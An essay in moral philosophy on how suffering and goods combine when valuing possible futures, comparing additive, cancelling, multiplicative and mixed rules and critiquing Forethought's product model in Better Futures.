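# How suffering and other bads count in multi-dimensional valuations of the future

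## The product model of a future's value and what it leaves out

People who want the long-run future to go well need a way to compare possible futures. Philosophers usually begin with goods and bads, which are things that make a future better or worse in their own right, such as a happy life or a life of agony. Some accounts then score a future along several dimensions, meaning respects in which it can do well or badly, such as happiness, autonomy or diversity. These accounts need a rule for combining the scores, and the choice of rule matters a great deal when a future holds both a lot of happiness and a lot of suffering.

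In August 2025, the research organisation Forethought published *Better Futures*, an essay series led by the philosopher William MacAskill. One of the essays, *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), argues that only a small share of the futures open to a surviving humanity would achieve most of what was possible. Part of its case is a model in which a future's value is the product of many factors.

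### A scale from extinction to the best feasible future

Moorhouse and MacAskill use a scale on which extinction has value 0 and the best feasible future has value 1. They define extinction as an outcome in which the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor takes its place. The best feasible future is at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, so it is exceptionally good but not the best imaginable.

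Gambles define the values of other futures. According to a footnote to Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, if having a future F for certain is exactly as good as a chance p of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, then v(F) = p. A future worth 0.5 is therefore exactly as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. A future worth more than 0.5 counts as mostly-great.

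That rule only reaches futures at least as good as extinction, but the same logic extends below zero if one turns the gamble round. Take a dystopia D, and find the probability q of D at which a gamble between D and the best feasible future is exactly as good as extinction. Then

q × v(D) + (1 − q) × 1 = 0, so v(D) = −(1 − q) / q.

Someone who is indifferent at even odds gives D a value of −1. Someone who would accept at most a one-in-ten chance of D gives it −9. Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves use negative values when they compare moral views, putting the worst feasible future at −1 on two of the views and at −10,000 on a third. On that third view, a 1 in 10,001 chance of the worst future cancels the value of an otherwise certain best future.

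The method works only for moral views that obey the axioms of expected utility theory. One of those axioms, continuity, rules out outcomes so bad that no odds could make the risk of them acceptable. A person can intelligibly hold that no chance of paradise, however high, could justify any chance of torment, but the method cannot represent that view on its scale.

The position of zero is also a choice. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a supplement to the series, defines value as the difference that Earth-originating intelligent life makes to the universe. If an AI takes over, fills space with worthless structures, and so displaces aliens who would have used the same resources well, the outcome is very negative by this definition, even though the structures contain no suffering. The supplement then proposes a different baseline for such cases, a takeover by non-sentient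 AIs with some valueless goal. This changes the sign of the same outcome's value, which is a reason to state the zero point before arguing about whether a future is "negative". In what follows, zero is near-term human extinction with no successor, and a negative value means worse than that.

### Adding the scores or multiplying them

Suppose a future has scores x₁ to xₙ on n dimensions. An additive rule gives each score a fixed weight and sums:

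V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

A multiplicative rule takes the product:

V = x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ

Multiplying the scores on each dimension, unlike adding them, makes the worth of a gain on one dimension depend on the scores on the others. Forethought gives an example with six scores: 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average, which is the additive rule with equal weights, is 0.78, but their product is 0.021. Nearly all of the loss comes from the score of 0.03. Raising it to 1 would increase the product to about 0.71, while raising the other five to 1 would increase it only to 0.03.

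*No Easy Eutopia* uses a toy model to argue that good futures are rare. Each of n dimensions gets a score drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1, and the value of the future is the product of the scores. The expected score on each dimension is 0.5, so the expected product is 2⁻ⁿ. For five dimensions that is 1/32, or about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile scores 0.034, so nearly three quarters of futures fall below the mean.

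The average of 0.03 is a raw product, not 3% of the value of the best feasible future, which falls well short of 1 in this model. Moorhouse and MacAskill put the best feasible future at around 0.48, but they use the 99.9th percentile, while their own definition uses the 99.99th. At the 99.99th percentile, the same distribution gives about 0.64. On that figure, the average future has about 5% of the value of the best feasible one, and only about 0.6% of futures count as mostly great.

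Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view fussy if few likely futures count as mostly great on it, and easygoing if many do. As a rough threshold, they suggest that a view is fussy if the chance of a mostly great future on it is below 1%, given survival and no more effort than today to bring about the very best outcomes. Their test case is a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live at any time, all wonderfully happy and free, with nature restored and very little suffering anywhere. In their illustrative numbers, that future is worth 0.8 on a view that caps how much value a future can have, but 0.0001 on a view with no cap, because the standard of comparison there is a civilisation spread across billions of galaxies. Whether a capped view is easygoing depends on whether it totals goods and bads separately or together.

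The support for the product model comes mostly from examples. A future of happy, free clones seems to fall far short of the ideal, and so does a future of happy engineered drones in great variety, even though each scores well on most dimensions. Total utilitarianism, which ranks futures by their total wellbeing, already has this multiplicative structure, since a vast population multiplied by almost no wellbeing each comes to almost nothing. These cases make it plausible that some dimensions depend on one another, but they don't show that all of them do or that the dependence is a simple product.

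The numbers also depend on two assumptions that nobody has measured, the independence of the scores and the number of factors. If all five uniform scores rise and fall in step, their expected product is 1/6, more than five times the toy model's figure. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, supposes hundreds of factors and concludes that an average future has something like 10⁻²⁰ of the value of a near-best one. About 66 uniform, independent scores would give the same result. Because splitting dimensions changes the output so much, the model is an illustration of fragility, and Moorhouse and MacAskill do call it a toy.

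If the product gives the six-score civilisation a value of 0.021, then on the value scale, having that civilisation for certain is no better than a gamble with a 2.1% chance of the best feasible future and a 97.9% chance of extinction. Most people would refuse to trade the civilisation for that gamble, since five of its six scores describe a superb place to live. Moorhouse and MacAskill grant that such conclusions seem bizarre, but hold that the alternatives are less plausible on reflection.

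### Lost value and negative value

The product of any set of numbers between 0 and 1 is also between 0 and 1. The toy model can therefore represent a future that has lost 99.9% of its potential, but not one that is worse than extinction. This limit comes from the multiplication, not from the essay's scale, which runs down to −10,000.

Adding a dimension for freedom from suffering would not solve this problem. A galaxy of torture chambers would score close to 0 on that dimension, so its product would also be close to 0. But a quiet, painless civilisation that scored close to 0 on diversity would get about the same value, and so would extinction. If a galaxy of torture chambers is worse than nothing at all, the model cannot represent that, because scores between 0 and 1 cannot have a negative product.

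Moorhouse and MacAskill's analogies for the model have the same limitation. They compare the value of a future with personal wealth, which roughly follows the lognormal distribution expected when many factors multiply. But a lognormal quantity is always positive, whereas people can owe more than they own. Their other comparison is with a person who has chronic pain or severe depression but does well in every other respect, and whose wellbeing may therefore be closer to the median life than to the best ones. This is persuasive for many cases, but it treats pain as a missing good. Some pain seems bad enough to make a stretch of life worse than unconsciousness, which a low score on "health" does not capture.

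Most of the essay is about lost value. It lists moral perspectives on which the present world is in the midst of a catastrophe because modern society has lost a significant fraction of the value it could have had. On these perspectives, the world need not be worse than extinction. The essay's concern about digital beings likewise covers both the chance that they suffer and the loss of the much better lives they might have had. But the prose also mentions futures with negative value. One example comes from critical-level views in population ethics, on which a life adds value only if its wellbeing exceeds some positive threshold. On such a view, a future full of happy but very short-lived beings could have negative value even though nobody in it suffers.

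*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* calls the restriction "a major mistake". Its examples are a humanity that spreads suffering wildlife across the universe, one that gives digital beings no moral consideration, and one that punishes wrongdoers excessively. Each could plausibly give a future negative value, so the post concludes that efforts to increase humanity's expected power could do harm.

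Moorhouse has since answered a version of this complaint. *Better Futures Highlight Week* (Tremlett, 2026) announced in April 2026 that the Effective Altruism Forum would feature the series for a week and that Moorhouse would take questions. One reader told him that the essays assume a net-positive future. Moorhouse agreed that the series does not discuss negative futures. He wrote that he and MacAskill had left them out to make a more focused argument about how to improve good futures, and not because they thought negative futures were worth ignoring or very unlikely in absolute terms. This fits MacAskill's statement at the outset, in *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), that people should take s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) seriously, and that these might be the top priority, depending on one's values and on what can be done about them.

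In the same exchange, Moorhouse warned against the opposite confusion, which is to assume that a future with one hundred-thousandth of the value of the best feasible one must be barren. All the joy, freedom and discovery in it would be real, and it could be wildly better than the world today. Its value is low only because things could have been so much better. So a wonderful future may have a value of 0.00001, very close on the scale to a future at −0.00001 that it would have been better never to bring about.

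Whether the future's expected value is positive or negative affects what we should do. The supplement to the series approximates that value as S × F, where S is the probability of avoiding a near-worthless future this century and F is the expected value if we do. With its illustrative figures of S = 0.8 and F = 0.1, raising S by one percentage point adds 0.001. If F were −0.1, the same increase would subtract 0.001. The supplement states the assumption that F is positive, which is necessary because its illustrative figures cannot establish this. *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, another forum essay, starts from the same dependence, arguing that the priority many people give to preventing extinction rests on the expected value of human survival and interstellar colonisation being highly positive.

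### A civilisation with 100 units of good and 10 of suffering

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a future that contains 10 units of good and 1 unit of bad with one that contains 5 units of good and no bad. A larger example with the same ten-to-one ratio helps show what different rules do. In this example, a flourishing civilisation contains 100 units of good, consisting of long, free and happy lives in great variety, and 10 units of suffering, perhaps among animals or digital minds to which its citizens give little thought.

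Happiness and agony have no common unit, so we can define one unit of suffering as the amount that one unit of good exactly offsets. On a simple linear view, a world with one unit of each is then worth the same as a world with neither. The exchange rate k, which is the number of units of good needed to offset one unit of bad, is therefore 1. Someone who thinks suffering weighs more can keep the same figures of 100 and 10 and raise k.

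Setting k at 1 is a starting convention, and even MacAskill does not hold it as his considered view. In a footnote to the collected series *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) estimates that, given uncertainty about which moral view is right, bads deserve roughly 4 to 10 times the weight of goods. At a weight of 10, it would take all 100 units of good to offset the 10 units of suffering.

The units have to be converted into values on the scale from 0 to 1. A linear view does this by dividing a future's net total by the net total of the best feasible future. Other views pass the totals through a curve, and a multiplicative view must first turn them into scores. The civilisation has 100 units of good and 10 units of suffering on every view, but the views differ on whether the suffering subtracts from the value of the good, cancels it, or multiplies it.

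## Three rules: suffering subtracts, cancels or multiplies

Let G stand for the total of goods in a future and B for the total of bads, so that the flourishing civilisation has G = 100 and B = 10. The simplest way to combine them is subtraction:

V = G − kB

The civilisation is worth 90 at an exchange rate of k = 1, 50 at k = 5 and −100 at k = 20, which is far worse than extinction. People disagree widely about how large k should be, but the rule always multiplies suffering by k and subtracts the result.

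Under a cancelling rule, suffering does nothing to the value of the goods until it reaches a tolerance t, and then it wipes that value out:

V = G if B is below t, and 0 otherwise

If the tolerance is 5 units, the civilisation is worth 0. A multiplier is more gradual. It scales the goods down by a factor that shrinks as suffering grows, for instance:

V = G × exp(−B/5)

The factor exp(−B/5) equals 1 when there is no suffering and falls to a half at about 3.5 units of suffering. At 10 units it is 0.135, so the civilisation is worth 13.5. The factor works like a score for freedom from suffering in a product model such as Forethought's.

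The constant 5 is arbitrary. If it were 50, the same civilisation would be worth 82, close to the 80 that subtraction gives at k = 2. We therefore can't distinguish the rules by the value they give a single future, since we can tune k or the constant to produce that value. The rules differ in how the value changes when the future changes.

### Doubling, removing and enlarging

The table shows what happens when the civilisation gets twice the goods, loses all its goods, or grows tenfold in every respect. It includes a multiplier that depends on the share of suffering rather than the amount, and two mixed rules that multiply the goods and then subtract B.

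| Rule | Original (100 good, 10 bad) | Goods doubled (200, 10) | Goods removed (0, 10) | Everything tenfold (1,000, 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction, k = 1 | 90 | 190 | −10 | 900 |
| Subtraction, k = 5 | 50 | 150 | −50 | 500 |
| Cancellation, tolerance 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Multiplier on amount | 13.5 | 27.1 | 0 | 0.000002 |
| Multiplier on share | 13.5 | 70.2 | 0 | 135 |
| Mixed, amount, k = 1 | 3.5 | 17.1 | −10 | −100 |
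| Mixed, share, k = 1 | 3.5 | 60.2 | −10 | 35 |

Under subtraction, the 10 units of suffering reduce the civilisation's value by 10k whether it has 100 units of good or 200. Under the multiplier on amount, they reduce it by G − V, which rises from 86.5 to 173 when the good doubles. The victims' pain is the same in both cases, but it removes twice as much value in the second because other people are happier.

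A little calculus shows why. If goods change by a small amount dG and bads by dB, the multiplier leaves V unchanged when

dG = (G/5) × dB

The multiplier also has an exchange rate, but it depends on how much good there is. At G = 100 it takes about 20 units of good to make up for one more unit of suffering. At G = 5 it takes one, and in a world with almost no goods it takes almost none. The high rate in good worlds can't be defended by saying that a rich and happy civilisation has less excuse for tolerating misery, because excuses concern blame and the rule is about value. The low rate is much harder to accept, because it gives extra suffering almost no weight in worlds with almost nothing good to offset it.

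Under the multiplying rule, each further unit of suffering also removes less value than the one before. In a civilisation with 100 units of good, the first unit of suffering removes 18.1 units of value, the tenth removes 3.0 and the fiftieth removes 0.001. Preventing an act of cruelty would therefore be urgent in a world with no others, but would hardly count in a world already full of them. The cancelling rule is an extreme case, because the bit of suffering that crosses the tolerance removes all 100 units and any further suffering removes nothing.

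When there are no goods, subtraction gives −10k. The multiplier and the cancelling rule both give 0, which ranks a world containing only suffering equal to an empty one. Worse, the multiplier gives a world with one unit of good and a million units of suffering a tiny positive V, and so ranks it above extinction.

If the civilisation grows tenfold, its value under subtraction also grows tenfold. Under a multiplier, the result depends on whether the factor is set by the amount of suffering or by its share. If it is set by the amount, the enlarged civilisation is worth 0.000002, although each part of it is just like the original. With this multiplier, a civilisation with the same ten-to-one mix of good and suffering would have its highest value at half the original size, where 50 units of good and 5 of suffering give 18.4. Any expansion beyond that size would lower its value.

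Using the share avoids this. The version in the table is

V = G × exp(−22 × B/(G + B))

where I have nothing deeper behind the 22 than that it reproduces the original 13.5.

 

The enlarged civilisation is then worth 135, ten times the original. Doubling the goods alone raises the value lost to suffering from 86.5 to 130, less than the 173 under the amount version. If the goods keep growing while the suffering stays at 10 units, the loss levels off at 220, or 22 per unit of suffering. So in a large and mostly happy future, a multiplier on the share gives almost the same result as subtraction with k = 22. The results differ much only when suffering makes up a substantial part of the whole. With 10 units of good and 100 of suffering, subtraction gives −90 even at k = 1, while the share multiplier gives a tiny positive number.

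### The mixed rule

Like the product model, a pure multiplier can never give a negative value. It can describe how suffering spoils what is good, but it has no place for the badness of the suffering itself. Adding a subtraction repairs this:

V = G × m − kB

Here m is a factor between 0 and 1 that falls as suffering grows. The formula reduces to plain subtraction if m is always 1, and to a pure multiplier if k is 0. With m = exp(−B/5) and k = 1, the original civilisation is worth 3.5. The world with only suffering has a negative value, −10, as it should if suffering is bad in its own right.

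The mixed rule makes it easy to count the same reaction twice. A person who feels that 10 units of torment ruin a civilisation might express this with a large k or a small m. Using both lowers the value more than either alone, so anyone who adopts the rule has to say which part of the reaction each term represents. With exp(−B/50) in place of exp(−B/5), the civilisation would be worth 72 at k = 1.

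The choice between amount and share matters more here. If m depends on the amount, enlarging the civilisation shrinks the goods' contribution to nothing while the subtraction keeps growing, so the tenfold version is worth −100. Any sufficiently large future with this mix would then be worse than extinction for any k above zero. If m depends on the share, the sign of the total value is the same at every size, and the civilisation is better than extinction as long as k is below 1.35.

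### Balancing off and defeat

"Cancel" can mean two things. At k = 10, the 10 units of suffering cancel the 100 units of good as a debt cancels a bank balance. Every happy life keeps its full value, and the total is zero because the suffering subtracts as much as the happy lives add. But under the cancelling rule, the happy lives themselves stop adding anything.

The philosopher Roderick Chisholm drew this distinction in a 1968 address, calling the former "balancing off" and the latter "defeat". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Roderick Chisholm* explains it through two pleasures of equal size. One person takes pleasure in what she believes to be Smith's pleasure, and another in what he believes to be Jones's pain. Chisholm stipulated that both beliefs might be mistaken, so the malicious pleasure can exist without any actual pain to balance it off. If it is still worth less than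 an ordinary pleasure of the same size, the whole (pleasure in Jones's supposed pain) has defeated some of the good in its part (the pleasure).

Bads can also be defeated. In Chisholm's example, a person is pained by her own past wrongdoing. The pain is bad on its own, but it seems a fitting response to having done wrong, so the whole state may be less bad than the pain, or even good. Here too, the wrongdoing might be imaginary, and there need not be a separate good that outweighs the pain.

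Zimmerman (2015), in *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities*, sorts the defeat of a good into three grades. Mitigation leaves some of the good's value (a factor between 0 and 1 in the formula), nullification leaves none (a factor of 0), and inversion turns the good into something bad (a negative factor). An exponential multiplier can only mitigate, and the cancelling rule nullifies. Negative factors cause additional difficulties when a product has several factors.

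All of these are cases of what G. E. Moore called an organic unity, meaning a whole whose value differs from the sum of the values of its parts. Moore accounted for the difference by giving the whole an extra value of its own. At k = 1, the parts of the civilisation add up to 90, so a verdict of 13.5 requires an extra term:

13.5 = 100 − 10 − 76.5

The subtraction rule has no such term. A defender of the multiplier has to explain why the combination is so bad that it lowers the value by 76.5 units beyond what the suffering itself subtracts, and why this penalty would grow if the happy people became happier.

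Chisholm's examples don't settle this, because they differ from the civilisation in where the bad part lies. *Chisholm's definition of organic unity* (Lemos 2010) sets out a definition on which a whole defeats some of the goodness of a part only if that part is better than the whole and contains any bad part that is worse than the whole. The second condition excludes ordinary balancing. The civilisation fails it because its suffering is worse than the whole and separate from the good part. This strict notion of defeat therefore can't account for the 76.5, although the civilisation could still be an organic unity of some other kind.

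Philosophers also dispute whether organic unities exist. Zimmerman agrees that malicious pleasure is bad, but doubts that its badness comes from a good part whose value has been inverted. He appeals to "evaluative inadequacy", roughly the idea that a bare state like "John is pleased" leaves out too much to have a value of its own. If so, malicious pleasure is simply a bad that belongs in B from the start, and subtraction can deal with it. *Organic Unities, Summation, and the Problem of Evil* defends the principle of organic unities against the objections that it is incoherent, that it leads to "evaluative schizophrenia", and that the usual examples don't support it.

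### Whose suffering the goods outweigh

Marilyn McCord Adams applied the idea of defeat to the problem of evil, the question of how a perfectly good and all-powerful God could permit suffering. In *Problems of Evil* (1988), she criticised two influential replies, by Nelson Pike and Alvin Plantinga. Pike suggested that suffering may be an indispensable part of the best of all possible worlds. Plantinga described a God who accepts evils as a consequence of creating free creatures, in a world where good outweighs evil overall.

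Adams objected that both of them defend God as a producer of "global goods" and distract from the question of God's goodness as an agent. She also denied that believers and atheists share a theory of value that could settle the matter. A philosopher who believes in a transcendent good will recognise kinds of happiness that an atheist's theory leaves out. She therefore invited Christian philosophers to show how God might use the goods of their own theory to defeat evils.

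A secular version of her complaint applies to the civilisation's net value of 90. That value is a global good, made up of benefits to citizens minus harms to animals or digital minds. The benefits outweigh the harms, but they don't make things any better for a creature in a cage. That creature's suffering would be defeated only if it were part of a whole that was better because of it, as remorse can be part of a decent response to wrongdoing. Some human hardships might meet this condition, but for an animal that lives in pain and then dies, it is hard to think of such a whole that doesn't depend on religious claims.

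A rule could allow for such cases by multiplying the bads as well as the goods. If half the suffering in the civilisation were fully defeated, subtraction at k = 1 would give 95 instead of 90. But to make this adjustment, we would need evidence that the suffering is defeated. Chisholm suggested only that all the evil in the world might be defeated or necessary for some greater good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought a wise defender of God would admit to not knowing whether it is.

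### Tainted joy and distant lives

A multiplier has intuitive appeal because joy seems tainted when it exists alongside atrocity. Suppose a town holds a concert every evening a mile from a prison camp. Even if the music is as good as it would be elsewhere and the audience enjoys it as much, many people would feel that the camp makes the concert less valuable. They would hesitate to value the concert and the camp separately and then add the results.

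Part of that feeling may concern the connection between the two. The audience might know about the camp and not care, or the camp's forced labour might have built the hall. These links make the example more like malicious pleasure, where the enjoyment has something wrong with it. They support a multiplier on the goods that depend on the suffering, and leave the other goods alone. If 30 of the civilisation's 100 units depended on mistreating animals or digital minds, the mixed rule would give, at k = 1,

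V = 70 + 30 × 0.135 − 10 = 64

This verdict is much milder than 3.5. It also implies the right sort of advice, because a citizen could restore the value of her pleasures by ending their dependence on cruelty.

Animal farming, Forethought's most vivid example of a present-day moral catastrophe, can also be counted without a multiplier. Moorhouse and MacAskill write that it gives tens of billions of animals a year lives of misery, and that this suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. Outweighing is subtraction with a large B, so the human gains can keep their full value even if the world is no better overall than it was centuries ago.

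The main objection to a general multiplier is that it makes a happy life on one planet worth less because of suffering on another, even when neither has any effect on the other. Subtraction avoids this because it is what Forethought calls separable, meaning that each parcel of space and time contributes independently to the value of the whole. Under the multiplier on amount, discovering 3.5 more units of suffering, whether in a remote galaxy or in a past century, would halve the contribution we assign to every happy life on Earth.

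Suppose that 50 units of suffering, and no goods, exist beyond the reach of any human ship. The multiplier then scales the value of human goods by exp(−10), or about 0.00005. Under a pure multiplier, this rescales the value of every human future equally, so their ranking stays the same. Under the mixed rule, the ranking can change, because goods count for almost nothing while preventable suffering still counts in full. If the unreachable region instead holds a million units of joy, the exchange rate for suffering on Earth rises to about 200,000, because each unit of suffering here reduces the value of all the joy there. Either way, how much people should care about suffering on Earth would depend on what exists in places they can never reach.

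A defender of the multiplier can answer that the distant life is no worse for the person living it. Zimmerman separates value for a person from value for the world when he grants that malicious pleasure might improve someone's own life while making the world worse. Similarly, a happy life might keep all its value for the person living it but add less to a world that also contains torment. On this view, accepting the multiplier doesn't demean the happy person, but it still seems strange that rescuing a thousand happy people would do less good for the world if strangers elsewhere were suffering.

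### Negativity dominance

The feeling that a little evil spoils a lot of good may also have a psychological explanation. *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion* (Rozin and Royzman, 2001) starts from cases of contamination. Brief contact with a cockroach makes a delicious meal inedible, but no food is delicious enough to make a plate of cockroaches appetising by touching it. The paper quotes a Russian saying to the same effect, in which a little tar ruins a whole barrel of honey, while adding a little honey to a barrel of tar makes no difference.

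Rozin and Royzman distinguish two effects. Negative potency means that a bad thing has more impact than a good thing of the same objective size, as when losing $100 feels worse than winning $100 feels good. Negativity dominance means that a combination feels worse than the sum of the feelings about its parts. If losing $100 feels as bad as winning $150 feels good, but the two together still feel bad, that is negativity dominance. Negative potency corresponds to a k above 1, and negativity dominance corresponds to the extra loss that a multiplier adds beyond the effect of k.

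In one survey they report, a few hundred psychology students said how many lives a murderer would have to save, each time risking his own, to be forgiven for one murder. The median answer was 25. This doesn't separate the two effects, since a student who simply gave murder 25 times the weight of a rescue would give the same answer. Forgiveness also concerns the murderer's character, and a person could think that saving two lives does more good than one murder does harm but still refuse to forgive.

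In a smaller, informal exercise, 14 students imagined a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and another person ten minutes of equally intense pleasure. None of them would press it. When asked what length of pleasure would change their minds, they gave no number below 800. Some may have been refusing to harm one stranger for another's benefit rather than judging the total. Direct tests of dominance are scarcer. When Rozin and Royzman asked people about losing and gaining the same $100, most gave the obvious answer of zero.

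If human minds automatically mark down mixtures of good and bad, people would feel that atrocity taints distant joy whether or not it does, so the feeling would be poor evidence for a multiplier. Work on contagion gives this argument some support, because even very slight contact with something disgusting produces nearly the full reaction. A very steep multiplier would produce the same pattern, but few people would, on reflection, defend reacting that way to a sweater that had briefly touched something disgusting.

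There are several reasons not to dismiss the feeling so quickly. Negativity bias is far from universal, as Rozin and Royzman acknowledge. People use positive words more often than negative ones and tend to remember good events better over time. The bias may also have a sound basis, since death is irreversible, while a creature that misses one meal can usually find another. There is also evidence that people give the bad extra weight mainly when it is inseparable from the good within a single object, as when a rancid taste ruins a soup. A believer in organic unities would expect this, because in those cases the parts form a real whole.

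But that last finding supports only the restricted multiplier. A rancid soup is a single object that one person tastes, whereas two planets with no contact form a single object only in the mind of someone picturing "the future". The way people judge character suggests another explanation. In an experiment that Rozin and Royzman describe, dishonest acts outweighed honest ones in people's judgments, but clever acts outweighed stupid ones, apparently because people give the most weight to the most revealing acts. An atrocity reveals a lot about a civilisation, so a reader told of 10 units of suffering may tacitly expect more. That would be a reason to raise the estimate of B, but not to lower the value of the goods.

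### Warming that multiplies and warming that subtracts

Economists who model climate change choose between similar rules. They need a "damages function" that turns a rise in temperature into a loss of welfare, and Weitzman (2010), in *What Is the "Damages Function" for Global Warming*, observed that the literature offered little guidance on why modellers had selected one form or another. A year earlier, Weitzman (2009), in *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Uncertain Discounting*, had set out the two main candidates. Let C be consumption, T the rise in temperature, and U the function that turns consumption into welfare. In the usual multiplicative form, warming reduces consumption by a factor L(T):

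W = U(C × L(T))

In the additive form, warming subtracts directly from welfare:

W = U(C) − bT²

The multiplicative form suits damage to things a richer society can replace or do without, such as crops and buildings. The additive form suits losses that more consumption doesn't make up for, such as extinctions of species. Weitzman argued that the additive form may make more sense.

A simple calculation shows how much the choice between the additive and multiplicative forms can matter. Let U(C) = −1/C, a standard curve on which extra consumption matters less as people get richer, and set today's consumption at 1. Suppose some amount of warming divides consumption by 1.05. Welfare then falls from −1/C to −1.05/C, a loss of 0.05/C. Suppose also that b is set so that the additive form gives the same loss at today's consumption, 0.05. After a century of 2% annual growth, consumption is 7.2 times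 as high. The multiplicative loss has shrunk to 0.007, while the additive loss is still 0.05.

The choice of form therefore changes how much today's generation should give up to spare people a century from now one year of that warming. With no discount for the passage of time itself, the most it should give up is 0.7% of one year's consumption under the multiplicative form and 4.8%, about seven times more, under the additive form. The warming would do the same damage to people now under both forms, so the whole difference comes from how the damage combines with future wealth.

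This reverses the pattern in the flourishing civilisation, where the multiplier made suffering reduce value by more as the goods increased. The pattern reverses because the climate formula multiplies consumption inside the curve U, which flattens as people get richer. If U were a straight line, U(C) = C, the multiplicative loss would grow with consumption, and the multiplicative form would be the one that implied seven times the effort. If U were logarithmic, the two forms would give the same result at every level of wealth, because the logarithm turns multiplication into addition.

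## What happens when a factor in a product is negative

A logarithm turns a product into a sum only if every factor is positive, but a future's scores can be zero or negative. Letting each score run from −1 to 1 and multiplying as before is the obvious way to represent futures worse than extinction, but it often assigns negative values to the wrong futures.

### Improvements that lower the value

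In one possible future, people are miserable (happiness −0.5) and live under someone else's control (autonomy −0.4). The product of the two scores is +0.2, which puts this future above extinction. If the people then win their freedom, raising autonomy to 0.4, but stay just as miserable, the value falls to −0.2, so under this rule oppression improves a civilisation whose members are already suffering.

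If even one score is negative, raising another can lower the value of the whole. With happiness at −0.5, raising diversity from 0.2 to 0.9 lowers the value from −0.1 to −0.45. In general, raising one score changes the value in proportion to the product of the others, so it lowers the value whenever an odd number of the others are negative.

Futures with an even number of negative scores, whose product is positive, need not be rare. Suppose a future has five dimensions, each with an independent 10% chance of a negative score. About 59% of futures then have no negative scores, while about 7% have two or four and so get a positive value. That 7% makes up roughly one in nine of the futures that rank above extinction when the scores are multiplied. The sign can also depend on how the modeller divides up the dimensions. A future that scores −0.5 for suffering and 1 for everything else is worth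 −0.5. If the modeller splits suffering into physical and mental, and each scores −0.5, the same future is worth +0.25.

When one factor is exactly zero, differences in the others don't affect the value. If happiness is 0, a future with perfect autonomy and diversity has the same value as one with none of either. This is also true in the toy product model, but there zero is the bottom of the scale. On a signed scale it is in the middle, where ordinary futures will cross it. At a happiness of 0.01, the same rise in diversity adds 0.007 to the value, and at −0.01 it subtracts 0.007. The amounts are tiny, but a difference in happiness that nobody could detect has changed whether more diversity makes the future better or worse.

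Logarithms and geometric means can also fail when a score is negative. Zero and negative numbers have no real logarithm. The geometric mean of n scores is the nth root of their product. For −0.5 and 0.2, it would be the square root of −0.1, which isn't a real number. For −0.5 and −0.4, it is about 0.45, far above both scores. With three dimensions, a real cube root always exists, so whether the geometric mean is defined can depend on whether the number of dimensions is odd.

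If a modeller ignored the signs while multiplying, then attached a minus sign if any score was negative, the miserable and oppressed civilisation would get −0.2, as it should. But greater diversity would still lower the value of a miserable future, and oppression could also raise it. With happiness at −0.5 and autonomy at 1, the value is −0.5. If autonomy falls to −0.1, the value rises to −0.05.

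### When more of something should be worse

Sometimes the reversal is correct. If a headache has a value of −3 per hour, two hours come to −6 and four hours to −12. Average welfare times population size works the same way, because adding equally miserable lives makes things worse. Each product multiplies a signed quality by an amount. An amount can't be negative, so the product never has two negative factors. A zero amount also correctly makes the product zero, since a pain that lasts no time does no harm, however intense it would have been.

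The theory of conjoint measurement provides a way to test whether two factors belong together in such a product. As Tversky (1967) described, researchers often cannot measure the factors independently and know only the order of their joint effects. The task is then to find scales for the factors, and a rule for combining them, that reproduce this order. Valuing futures is such a case, because people have no instrument for measuring autonomy but can say which of two futures they think is better.

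In 1971, David Krantz and Amos Tversky set out conditions that a ranking has to meet if a particular rule produced it, and the textbook *Foundations of Measurement*, which they wrote with Duncan Luce and Patrick Suppes, developed the theory in the same year. Their condition for products with signed factors is sign dependence. Factor A is sign-dependent on factor B if the levels of B fall into positive, zero and negative groups such that:

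- at every positive level of B, the levels of A have the same order
- at every negative level of B, they have exactly the reverse order
- at a zero level of B, all levels of A are equally good

Any group may be empty. Every signed product satisfies this condition, so a ranking that violates it can't come from one. Further conditions are needed to show that a ranking does come from a signed product. An additive rule satisfies a simpler condition, independence, which requires the levels of A to have the same order whatever the level of B.

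Products of positive scores also satisfy independence. Because the logarithm of a positive product is a sum, adding rescaled scores can produce any ranking of futures that multiplying the original scores produces. People's rankings of wholly good futures therefore can't show that value is multiplicative, although their choices between gambles might. Birnbaum (1974), in *Nonadditivity of Personality Impressions*, noted that models of how people form impressions of one another are similarly harder to tell apart if researchers assume only that people's ratings preserve the order of their impressions. Crossovers are more informative, because if one future ranks above another when happiness is high and below it when happiness is low, no relabelling of the value scale will remove the switch.

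Whether two dimensions of a future pass this test depends on the pair. Duration and number of lives each pass easily when paired with quality of life, since more of either is better when life is good and worse when life is bad. Autonomy seems to fail, because someone who prefers freedom to subjection for happy people will usually prefer it for miserable people too, and so shouldn't multiply autonomy by signed happiness.

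Whether diversity should make a negative value worse depends on why people value it. Some value it because they think copies of an experience count for less than the original. They should also think that a trillion different torments are worse than a trillion identical ones, so for them the fall from −0.1 to −0.45 is at least in the right direction. Others value variety for its own sake and have no reason to think it makes misery worse. Diversity is part of measuring the amount of experience in the first case and a separate good in the second, so a modeller who multiplies by it needs to say which they mean.

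### Adding a constant to every score

One might avoid negative factors altogether by adding the same constant to every score before multiplying. Take two futures with scores of (−2, 8) and (1, 3). Adding 3 to each score gives

1 × 11 = 11 and 4 × 6 = 24,

so the second future is better. Adding 100 gives

98 × 108 = 10,584 and 101 × 103 = 10,403,

so the first is better. Nothing about the futures has changed. The order switches at a constant of 9.5, where both products are 131.25.

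Expanding the product shows why. For scores a and b and a constant c,

(a + c) × (b + c) = ab + c(a + b) + c²

The last term is the same for every future, so the ranking depends on the first two, and the constant c determines how multiplicative the rule is. As c grows, the middle term outweighs the first, and the ranking approaches that of simple addition, where (−2, 8) wins by 6 to 4. When c is just above 2, the score of −2 becomes a factor close to zero, which makes the whole product small.

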